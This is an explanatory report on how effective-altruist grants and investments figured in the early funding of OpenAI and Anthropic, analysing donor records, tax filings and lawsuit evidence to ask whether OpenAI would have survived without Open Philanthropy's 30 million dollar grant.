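# Effective-altruist money in the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and what would have happened without it

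## What is effective-altruist capital, and what does it mean to ask what it changed?

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading artificial intelligence companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Several former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. Both companies took early money from people and organisations close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy committed 30 million dollars to OpenAI in 2017, and its executive director joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who had made their fortunes in technology, were among the first investors in Anthropic in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested 500 million dollars in Anthropic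 in 2022.

Who paid is mostly a matter of record, but it is much harder to establish what the payments changed, because that depends on what other people would have done if these funders had kept their money.

### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) dates the term to 3 December 2011, when MacAskill and sixteen others chose it while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill, a philosopher, defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then acting on the answer. His definition includes no duty to sacrifice. Some members pledge a tenth of their income for life, some choose a career on the movement's advice, and some do neither. The movement has no membership test, so it is hard to sort donors into those who belonged and those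 who did not.

A good deal of the movement's money has gone to cheap measures against diseases of poverty, such as malaria nets. Effective altruists took up AI because they choose causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people already work on it, and how much extra effort would help. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's own website, estimates that a few thousand researchers work on AI alignment, while hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, work on making AI systems more powerful. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems further human values even when they match or surpass human abilities. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. For them, a disaster in which humanity lost control of its future would outweigh almost anything else.

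Holden Karnofsky, who later took the OpenAI board seat, doubted for years that advanced AI might be dangerous. He first met people who told him so in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled in 2016 that he had found the idea fun to discuss but doubted it mainly because nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse it. He took their silence to mean that good counterarguments existed. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he came to think that most AI researchers had not engaged with the question. He expected them to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he saw it win serious attention.

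By May 2016 Karnofsky was ready to make AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, at 10 per cent or more within twenty years. He feared that people would misuse such systems, or that systems pursuing the wrong goals would cause accidents. He did not think a catastrophic accident likely, and he called much of his own reasoning highly debatable. His argument was that even a modest probability matters a great deal when the stakes are enormous. Whether or not one accepts it, this argument explains why a grantmaker that had grown out of charity evaluation was soon willing to make a very large grant to a laboratory that built AI.

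### The funders

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommends the grants and Good Ventures pays them. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported that it had helped the couple give over 4 billion dollars (Coefficient Giving 2025).

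Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had very close ties to the movement at the time of the OpenAI grant. MacAskill wrote that Good Ventures was committed to effective altruist principles. Karnofsky, in the same 2016 document for Open Philanthropy, called the community the closest thing his organisation had to a natural "peer group" and said it now wanted to fund the community's growth, which it had earlier declined to do. But he counted himself among those who sympathised with the movement's goals without being "tightly integrated into the community".

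Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, became worried about AI through the blog posts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, before the term "effective altruism" existed. He has given money to many groups that study existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent ruin on a similar scale. By 2018 he was speaking on stage at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, and he described the organisations he supported as almost entirely nonprofits. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

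The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Polaris Ventures, took part in the same sale. It is the least known of these funders. It shared the movement's concern with long-term risks, but a public statement that it belonged to the movement is hard to find.

Bankman-Fried is the easiest to classify as an effective altruist. He ran FTX and had founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and he said openly that he was making money to give it away, which effective altruists call earning to give. Fortune (2025) reported that he also backed several efforts to reduce the danger from AI. When FTX bought its Anthropic shares in 2022, he was one of the best-known effective altruists in the world, and the movement welcomed him until November of that year.

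### A narrow count and a broad one

In this report, effective-altruist capital means grants or investments from people or organizations that, when they provided the money, publicly identified with effective altruism or based their giving on its ideas. This includes funders who later drifted away from the movement and excludes those who took it up only afterwards.

Two cases are hard to classify under this definition. The first is Moskovitz. When Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A, the company's first large sale of shares, it listed Moskovitz himself among the investors and did not mention Good Ventures. The philosopher Bauer, in a caption in an introduction for general readers, ranks him among the world's wealthiest effective altruists. But effective altruism guided his giving, and buying shares is not giving. Rich people with charitable foundations buy shares all the time. Still, Anthropic's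 stated business was AI safety, a cause his foundation had funded for years, so his investment was probably not a coincidence.

Tallinn is the other. He spoke at the movement's events and funded work it valued. But he had reached his view of AI separately, and someone can share a conclusion with effective altruists without being one. The movement grew out of several overlapping communities, including charity evaluators and people who argued about AI online. Tallinn belonged to the online AI community before the charity evaluators had much to do with it.

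Because fair-minded people can disagree about Moskovitz and Tallinn, this report uses two counts. The narrow count includes money only if, by the date of payment, the payer had publicly declared a tie to effective altruism, either for itself or for the fund that paid. It covers the OpenAI grant from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and the Anthropic shares bought by Bankman-Fried, FTX, Alameda and the colleagues who invested with him. The broad count adds the personal investments of Moskovitz and Tallinn and the investment by the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Both counts exclude two other Series A investors, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and James McClave, for whom there is no clear evidence either way.

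The choice of count makes no difference for OpenAI, where both counts include only the same grant. For Anthropic, the Series A contained no effective-altruist capital on the narrow count, but on the broad count an effective altruist led the round.

The narrow count is weakest where it includes FTX. The company also held plenty of ordinary investments, so a reader might fairly ask why its corporate money counts when Moskovitz's personal money doesn't. It counts because Bankman-Fried had declared that he would give away his whole fortune, while Moskovitz had made no such declaration about this purchase. There is also a question of whose money it was. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and Fortune reported that the proceeds from selling the Anthropic stake went towards repaying them. The money still counts because the definition depends on who decided to invest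 it, though "effective-altruist" describes that decision rather than the depositors.

### Grants, shares and board seats

A grant is a gift that the recipient doesn't have to repay and that gives the funder no ownership. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant to OpenAI of 10 million dollars a year for three years as "general support", which left OpenAI free to choose how to spend it. A funder's remaining influence comes mostly from the recipient's hope of renewal, and Open Philanthropy planned a fuller review at the end of the three years to decide whether to continue.

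A buyer of shares owns a stake in the company. The stake can grow in value or become worthless, and the buyer can usually sell it. Its percentage of the company normally shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others, which investors call dilution. Some shares carry a vote on how the company is run, but FTX's shares in Anthropic did not. An investor can also plan to give the returns away. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly that, investing in AI and then spending the proceeds on AI safety.

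Other things being equal, an investment in shares should be easier to replace than a grant. If one investor declines, the company can approach anyone who wants a profit. An organization that is refused a grant has to find another donor, and in 2017 few philanthropists gave tens of millions to AI research.

A board seat gives a funder a different kind of influence from money. A nonprofit has no owners, so its board of directors is the highest authority. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves major changes to the organisation. Each director has one vote, a right to information and a regular chance to argue. Funders do not usually get a seat with a grant, and Open Philanthropy called the structure of its OpenAI grant unusual. Karnofsky was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and he planned to visit the office about once a week.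 He meant to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and less from the money. The grant could therefore have done what Open Philanthropy wanted even if it made little difference to OpenAI's finances.

### What it means to ask what the money changed

Suppose a village hall needs a new roof costing 10,000 pounds, and a retired teacher pays the whole bill in March. Two farmers had already agreed to split it if nobody else came forward by summer. The hall would have survived and got its roof without her, so her gift only brought the repair forward a few months and kept the hall dry that spring. Now suppose she also asked that the youth club have the hall free on Fridays, which would never have occurred to the farmers. Then her gift also changed how the village uses the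 hall for as long as the arrangement lasts.

A question about what would have happened otherwise is a counterfactual question. A contribution's *counterfactual weight* is the difference it made, compared with what would probably have happened without it. The farmers' 10,000 pounds is *replacement money*, the funds that others would have supplied had the giver stayed out. A large payment can carry little weight if replacement money was close at hand, and a small one can carry a lot if there was none. (Putting numbers on this is possible, with some strain.)

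Each laboratory needs more than one verdict, because the money might have changed its *existence* (whether it came to be or survived), its *timing* (how fast it grew) or its *form* (its legal structure and the commitments it made). OpenAI was already fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy published its grant, so the money could only have affected its survival, not its founding. Anthropic sold its first shares within months of starting, so whether it would have existed at all without the money is an open question.

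A fair comparison removes Open Philanthropy's payment to OpenAI but keeps the personal relationships between the people involved. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis went on to lead Anthropic. These people would still have known one another and talked about AI if Open Philanthropy had never paid OpenAI. Removing their relationships along with the payment would credit or blame the money for everything that effective altruists did at either laboratory.

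How large an effect was is also a separate question from whether it was good. A critic who thinks the grant sped up a dangerous race and an admirer who thinks it made OpenAI more careful both believe that it mattered. Someone else may think the grant was a mistake but changed very little.

### Timeline, December 2015 to November 2022

- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
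- **May 2016:** Karnofsky announces that Open Philanthropy will make risks from advanced AI a major priority.
- **March 2017:** Open Philanthropy publishes its three-year grant to OpenAI and the plan for Karnofsky to join the board.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI sets up a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns have a limit and the nonprofit keeps control.
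- **July 2019:** Microsoft announces an investment of 1 billion dollars in OpenAI.
- **December 2020:** OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving. He and several colleagues start Anthropic in the following months.
- **2021:** Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board ends.
- **28 May 2021:** Anthropic announces a Series A of 124 million dollars, led by Tallinn.
- **April 2022:** Anthropic announces a Series B, its second large sale of shares, of 580 million dollars, led by Bankman-Fried.
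- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy.

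## How much of OpenAI's early money came from effective altruists?

OpenAI's nonprofit received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Good Ventures gave $30 million of that, a little over a fifth, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Tallinn and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, gave smaller amounts. The rest came from people and companies with no declared tie to effective altruism, above all Elon Musk.

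Much of the detail is public because Musk sued. He co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and in 2024 accused Altman and others of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Before the trial, the two sides signed a list of 56 undisputed facts that included a ledger of contributions. The list went into evidence on 29 April 2026, according to a catalogue of the exhibits on Hugging Face. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. An appeal could revive the claims, but it would have little effect on the sums both sides had already accepted.

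### The billion dollars at the launch

Altman proposed Moskovitz as one of the laboratory's five governors before it had a name. On 24 June 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk a plan for an AI laboratory of seven to ten people. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the plan. The other governors would be Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

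So Altman was thinking of Moskovitz as a governor 21 months before Open Philanthropy published its grant. That is weak evidence that effective altruism influenced the plan, because Altman listed him beside two other billionaire philanthropists who did not belong to the movement. It is unclear whether Altman ever raised the idea with Moskovitz. By November Altman was proposing a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's research director. Moskovitz, Gates and Omidyar never sat on the board.

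The funding plan also changed quickly. In October Altman suggested to Musk that they start with a $100 million commitment from him, and asked whether he could donate another $30 million over five years. Altman still hoped to sign up Gates and expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline, because Facebook had its own AI lab. In late November Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were working out how to announce a $1 billion commitment.

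When OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, it said its funders had "committed" 1 billion dollars. The announcement named Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit that Y Combinator had set up. The list did not include Moskovitz, Tallinn, Good Ventures or any other effective-altruist funder.

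OpenAI did not have the full billion dollars in hand, and it said at the time that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the sum in the next few years. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he alone had pledged the full billion, and on the witness stand he conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes." The founders' private budget was $105 million over three years, about a tenth of the billion. In February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year, Altman was to give $10 million a year, and other donors were to make up $5 million a year. The plan did not depend on a large effective-altruist grant.

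### What arrived each year

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* reproduces the main figures from OpenAI's Form 990s, the returns on which American charities report their income to the tax authorities each year. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. The last column shows Good Ventures' share of each year's donations, assuming it paid $10 million a year in three equal instalments, as Open Philanthropy had planned.

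| Year | Total revenue | Donations | Good Ventures' share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 13.8 | none |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 30% |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 20% |
| 2019 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 30% |
| 2020 | 3.5 | 2.7 | none |
| All five years | 132.4 | 133.2 | 22.5% |

Donations exceeded revenue in 2019 because OpenAI booked a loss of 2.6 million under "other revenue", which more than offset the 1 million it earned in rent. Measured against revenue, the 2019 share is 31 per cent. The five-year total of donations matches the approximately 133.2 million for 2016 to 2020 that OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025, when it asked the judge to decide the case without a trial.

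These returns cover only the nonprofit. From March 2019 investors could put money into OpenAI's new capped-profit company, and Microsoft's $1 billion, announced that July, went there. This explains why donations nearly stopped in 2020. The answer therefore depends on where "early" ends. Effective altruists supplied over a fifth of the donations, but their share falls below 3 per cent if Microsoft's $1 billion is included.

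### Musk's 38 million

Musk gave more than anyone else, though less than he used to claim. In March 2023 he posted that he had donated about $100 million, and he has also put the figure at around $50 million. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that he had admitted in a deposition to being mistaken about the $100 million. In court he put the figure at $38 million "in monetary terms".

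That total includes rent. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes it as quarterly donations plus payments for OpenAI's office, and the arithmetic bears this out. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, wrote in August 2017 that Musk had given 15.4 million in 2016 and 16 million in 2017, which leaves 6.6 million for the later years. Musk made his last quarterly gift of 5 million in May 2017 but went on paying the rent until 2020. At the 2017 rate of 175,000 dollars a month, three years of rent would cost 6.3 million. Four Tesla cars, which OpenAI acknowledged in January 2018 as a gift worth about 250,000, bring the sum to 6.55 million, almost exactly the gap. (Musk testified that he had given the cars to individual employees. The agreed facts treat them as a gift to OpenAI.)

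The $133 million that OpenAI reported probably already includes the rent. The exhibits include records that list the monthly lease payments as grants from Musk's charitable fund to OpenAI. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which sets out the 2018 return line by line, shows that OpenAI spent $2.27 million on occupancy, close to the $2.1 million that a year of rent would cost. OpenAI therefore seems to have received the rent money as a gift and then paid the bill itself. If none of the rent went through its books, four and a half years at $175,000 a month would add at most about $9.5 million to the total, and Good Ventures' share would fall from 22.5 to 21 per cent.

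Birchall counted 15.4 million from Musk in 2016, but OpenAI reported only 13.8 million from all its donors that year. The difference probably arose because Musk's early gifts went through YC Org, a Y Combinator charity. OpenAI did not yet have its own charitable status, so YC Org acted as its fiscal sponsor and accepted donations on its behalf. YC Org may have passed some of the money on later or spent some of it directly. Either way, Musk paid for nearly all of OpenAI's first year, so he had some grounds for telling Altman in 2022 that he had provided almost all of the earliest funding.

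OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had made no cash donations to OpenAI. He had paid two donor-advised funds and YC Org, which then made gifts to OpenAI. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction, but the charity legally owns the money and the donor may only advise on where it goes next. This distinction mattered a good deal in the lawsuit, but it matters very little for working out who financed OpenAI, because Musk chose the recipient, just as Open Philanthropy chose the recipient of money that legally belonged to Good Ventures.

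Musk does not count as an effective-altruist funder under either part of the test, because he came to fear AI independently of the movement and it did not guide his gifts to OpenAI. Many effective altruists would have agreed with what he told Altman in November 2015, that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat". Counting him would raise the movement's share to 51 per cent.

### Newell, Hoffman and the others

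Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve, gave OpenAI $20,008,279 in 2018. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* takes the sum from the list of undisputed facts and ranks it second among the donations from people other than Musk, presumably behind Good Ventures' $30 million. Newell's gift made up 40 per cent of that year's donations and 15 per cent of the five-year total. In April 2018 he was also the only member of OpenAI's informal advisory board. He gave two thirds as much as Good Ventures, but his part in OpenAI's early history gets far less attention.

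Newell was one of several donors OpenAI (2018) welcomed that February, on the day it announced that Musk would leave the board. The others were Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Michael Seibel of Y Combinator, and the Olympic athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton. OpenAI said it wanted a broader base of funders and that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". It aimed to raise 100 million in 2018 and raised just under half of that, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). The article lists the year's major donors as Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Fidelity Charitable, Newell, Good Ventures, Amazon Web Services and Alameda.

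Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds, so its entry in the list of donors doesn't identify who recommended the gift. The Musk Foundation applied for an account there in June 2017, and some or all of Fidelity's entry may be Musk's rent payments. Adding up the list name by name could therefore count that money twice.

Hoffman was clearly one of the more important remaining donors. In an October 2022 exchange with Sutskever, published by The Verge (2026), Altman credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when nobody else would. Altman himself seems to have given less than he planned. The founders' budget included 10 million a year from him, but in 2017 Musk's 16 million and a first instalment of 10 million from Good Ventures would leave only about 7 million for all other donors, so he can hardly have given the full amount that year.

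Putting the known sums together gives this ledger for 2016 to 2020, on the assumption that all of Musk's money is in the reported total:

| Donor | Millions of dollars | Share of donations | Effective-altruist capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | about 38 | 28.5% | No |
| Good Ventures | 30 | 22.5% | Yes, on both counts |
| Gabe Newell | 20 | 15% | No |
| Everyone else, including Hoffman, Amazon, Altman, Tallinn and Alameda | about 45 | 34% | Alameda on the narrow count, Tallinn on the broad one |

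Amazon's contribution is hard to count because part of what the cloud companies offered was computing, not cash. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation of computing worth 50 million dollars over three years. The supplier was evidently Microsoft, since they went on to compare its terms with Amazon's. Charities do not report donated services as income on Form 990, so this offer would not be included in the 133 million. Counting it at face value would cut Good Ventures' share to 16 per cent. But face value overstates the supplier's contribution, since spare computing costs a cloud company less than its list price and OpenAI could not have paid a researcher with it.

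### The smaller effective-altruist gifts

Alameda's gift belongs in the narrow count of effective-altruist capital if one accepts that Bankman-Fried had already declared his intentions by 2018, when few people outside the movement and the cryptocurrency business had heard of him. Tallinn's gift belongs only in the broad count. The choice of count therefore makes a small difference for OpenAI.

Tallinn and Alameda each gave less than Newell's 20 million, since he was the second-largest donor. If Alameda gave in 2018, its gift was part of the roughly 18 million left from that year's donations after subtracting Newell's gift, 10 million from Good Ventures and a year of Musk's rent. That 18 million also included gifts from Hoffman, Amazon and everyone else. If Tallinn and Alameda gave 5 million between them, a guess used only for illustration, the effective-altruist share of all donations would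 be 26 per cent instead of 22.5.

Alameda's gift also shows that Bankman-Fried was paying for AI research at OpenAI four years before FTX bought its stake in Anthropic, and before FTX existed. His interest in the field therefore predated the exchange's wealth.

### When Good Ventures paid

The yearly shares are less certain than the overall one because they rest on the assumption of equal instalments. They also depend on the year in which each donation is counted. According to a note in OpenAI's 2018 tax return, a donor pledged 20 million dollars in 2017 that did not reach OpenAI until 2018. OpenAI counted the money in 2018 for tax purposes but in 2017 in its financial statements. On the financial statements' basis, the totals are about 53 million for 2017 and 30 million for 2018. Good Ventures' 10 million a year would then be 19 per cent of the 2017 total and 33 per cent of the 2018 total,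 nearly the reverse of the shares based on the tax figures.

OpenAI did not name the donor who made the pledge. Newell is the natural guess, since his gift was only 8,279 dollars more than the pledge and OpenAI welcomed him as a new donor in February 2018, but Good Ventures fits too. After paying a first instalment of 10 million, it still owed exactly 20 million. If it paid the whole balance in 2018, it supplied 40 per cent of that year's donations and nothing in 2019. That would leave less than 10 million in 2018 for Hoffman, Amazon, Alameda, Musk and the rest, which is possible but tight. Good Ventures is a private foundation and has to list its grants in its annual tax returns, which would show when it paid.

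Neither version changes the total, and going by the tax figures, neither changes 2017 much. That year Musk and Good Ventures together gave about $26 million of the $33 million OpenAI received, and in August Musk put his quarterly payments on hold.

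## Would OpenAI have survived without Open Philanthropy's 30 million dollars?

OpenAI would probably have survived. It was fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy published the grant, and its harder period came after Musk stopped his quarterly gifts in August 2017. OpenAI did not announce its first investors until March 2019. Between those dates it depended on donations, and Good Ventures was one of its largest remaining donors.

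### Nineteen months without Musk's quarterly gifts

In the summer of 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money than a charity. OpenAI (2024) wrote that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and that he withheld funding in the middle of the talks. According to Bloomberg, Musk says he started to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during the negotiations. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, his liaison to OpenAI, sent him the others' questions about how much control he wanted and for how long. According to the court documents in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk replied, "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."

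The missing gifts came to $5 million a quarter. Altman testified that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring" with "an extremely short runway of cash", meaning that its cash would soon run out at its current rate of spending, The Verge reported. He also told the jury that Musk had "abandoned us", according to Euronews (2026). Altman had an obvious reason to make Musk's withdrawal sound damaging, but the tax figures support his account. Siviq shows that OpenAI ended 2017 with $6.8 million in cash and short-term savings, less than three months' spending at that year's average rate. It also owed about $3 million to officers, directors or other insiders. Siviq lists this loan among the assets, but the totals add up only if OpenAI was the borrower. It is unclear who lent the money.

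In 2018 OpenAI raised only half of the $100 million it wanted, slightly less than it spent that year. Altman testified that this was not nearly enough for OpenAI's plans, which required hundreds of millions of dollars and later billions (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Investors solved OpenAI's funding problem in 2019. When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company in March, it named Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures among the first investors. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, reports that Vinod Khosla put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla said this was twice as large as any first investment he had made in forty years, and that he sent his own investors a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, about nineteen times what OpenAI spent in 2018, and from then on the grant made no difference to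 OpenAI's survival.

### How many months the grant bought

OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. The $30 million grant would have covered roughly a year of spending at the 2017 rate, or seven months at the 2018 rate.

| | At the 2017 rate | At the 2018 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per month | $2.4 million | $4.3 million |
| How long $10 million lasts | 4.2 months | 2.3 months |
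| How long $30 million lasts | 12.6 months | 7.0 months |

The first year of Open Philanthropy's grant paid for about four months of OpenAI's work in 2017, and the full $30 million would have covered about seven months in 2018.

Good Ventures planned to pay its first $10 million in 2017. If it did, and if every other donor would have given the same amount anyway, OpenAI would have run out of cash in late November without that $10 million and finished the year about $3 million short.

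At the end of 2018 OpenAI had $19.2 million in cash and savings. Good Ventures had by then paid either $20 million or the full $30 million, depending on when the later instalments arrived. Without $20 million, OpenAI would have run out of money at the end of December and, at the same rate of spending, would have needed about $11 million from somebody else to reach the March 2019 announcement. Without $30 million, it would have run out in October and needed about $21 million.

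In practice managers cut spending before the money runs out, and OpenAI had plenty to cut. Staff cost $15.4 million in 2018, so $30 million would have paid them for almost two years. Siviq's breakdown doesn't itemise about $31 million of the other spending, most of which presumably went on rented computing. OpenAI could have run fewer and smaller experiments and kept its whole staff. The grant therefore probably mattered more to how fast OpenAI grew than to whether it survived.

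It is hard to say how much slower OpenAI would have been. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000. He estimated that they would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. One instalment from Good Ventures would have covered more than half of the total.

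But Sutskever also wrote that the team was now mainly short of smart people to try out ideas, and OpenAI hired roughly on schedule. He had planned for 120 staff by January 2019, and the 2018 tax return lists 113 employees. In private notes from 6 November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, but added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) while fighting Musk's lawsuit. Brockman was working out what to tell Musk when he wrote them, so this may not have been his frank opinion.

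### Moskovitz's "effectively 0%"

Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, has made the fullest case that OpenAI could have done without it. In replies on a forum for effective altruists, he wrote that he had reread messages from 2016 and talked with Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have had less runway, and so would have raised its next round and set up the for-profit company sooner. He also thought the other early funders might have promised more.

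This conclusion is convenient for Moskovitz, because critics say the grant sped up AI development. If OpenAI would have found the money anyway, the grant did not speed up AI development. Moskovitz made this argument himself, and added that he hoped the grant had slowed it down.

Still, some of his case fits the other evidence. He remembered Altman inviting Open Philanthropy to join in and being relaxed about a refusal. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) records that OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy then proposed the much broader grant. A laboratory desperate for cash would probably have asked for more. The realistic alternative to the $30 million might therefore have been a smaller grant for safety research. Another participant in the discussion wondered why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money.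 Moskovitz answered that young companies commonly give their major investors seats and lose little by it.

The founders were also thinking about a for-profit company before the cash ran short. On 21 July 2017 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit through the end of the year and add a for-profit from 2018. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency, before dropping the idea. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say Altman was discussing the capped-profit structure with Microsoft by November 2018. So OpenAI could plausibly have held its first investment round in the autumn of 2018 instead of March 2019. That would not have helped in November 2017, when the talks with Musk had just collapsed and the founders had not agreed on a company whose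 shares they could sell.

A participant in the discussion argued that the question should be whether OpenAI would have gotten results good enough to attract someone like Microsoft before its money ran out, rather than whether it would have started. Nobody could predict which experiments would work. They compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a one in a hundred chance of producing a very impressive model.

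Suppose each draw has a one in a hundred chance of success and other donors pay for 100 draws. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Thirty more draws, paid for by the grant, raise it to 73 per cent. But if other donors would have paid for 1,000 draws, success is already almost certain and the grant adds practically nothing. Although the one in a hundred chance is invented, the comparison shows that the effect of the grant depends heavily on how much other money OpenAI could raise, as the participant acknowledged.

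Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy. When its funding ran out, OpenAI needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, and it could do that with a much less impressive model than it would need to raise $1 billion. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did pure research for most of its life, and said that raising money there took an investor who was excited about the story, along with some smaller milestones.

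Moskovitz was probably right that OpenAI did not need a billion-dollar result to raise more money, but few investors were willing to fund it without one. Hoffman told Rivlin (2025), in *How OpenAI lost Musk and took aim at “something magical”*, that OpenAI had no business plan or product plan when he led the first commercial round. Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he invested because he feared Chinese dominance and wanted another Western AI effort besides Google's. He apologised to his own backers for the investment, so he probably did not have many rivals for the deal. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) also reports that Altman's decision to take no shares put some potential investors off.

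### Who would have paid instead

The weakest part of Moskovitz's case is his suggestion that OpenAI could have drawn on the "up to $1B" promised by its original funders. Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever the others did not provide, but he stopped paying. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had not expected to supply 70 per cent of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. The 70 per cent figure was about right, since his gifts and rent came to two thirds of the donations that OpenAI reported for 2016 and 2017. Altman, who had planned to give $10 million a year, testified that he gave $3.75 million when OpenAI started.

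Hoffman is a much better candidate for the donor who kept OpenAI alive. By OpenAI's account, he covered salaries and operations when Musk withheld money in late 2017. Rivlin describes a panicky call in 2018 in which Altman told Hoffman that Musk was cutting off his support, and Hoffman promised another $10 million, as much as Good Ventures gave in a year. In the 2022 exchange about Hoffman, Altman told colleagues that the situation had been "pretty existential". He was defending Hoffman, who had upset them by co-founding a rival AI company, so he had some reason to exaggerate. But if OpenAI needed Hoffman's $10 million that badly while Good Ventures was also giving, it would have needed about twice as much from him without Good Ventures.

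Newell's $20 million in 2018 could also have filled the gap. He may have been the unnamed donor who pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid in 2018. If so, OpenAI had a pledge from a new donor worth two thirds of the grant when its bank balance was lowest, and could perhaps have borrowed against it. If the pledge came from Good Ventures, it was part of the grant and OpenAI would have lost it too.

Donors other than Good Ventures gave OpenAI between $30 million and $40 million in 2018. OpenAI was asking for twice what it got, so it would surely have taken another $10 million from any donor willing to give it. The replacement money would therefore have had to come from existing donors who gave more once they saw that OpenAI was in trouble, as Hoffman did.

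The grant was also easier to replace in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy made it, than a few months later. Musk was still donating then, and Open Philanthropy could reasonably write that OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue. By the end of the year, money from the largest of those sources had almost stopped.

### Did the grant attract other donors?

If Open Philanthropy's support persuaded others to give, OpenAI would have lost more than $30 million without it. Tallinn and Alameda are the most likely examples, since both had ties to effective altruism and appeared as donors after the grant, but they gave relatively little.

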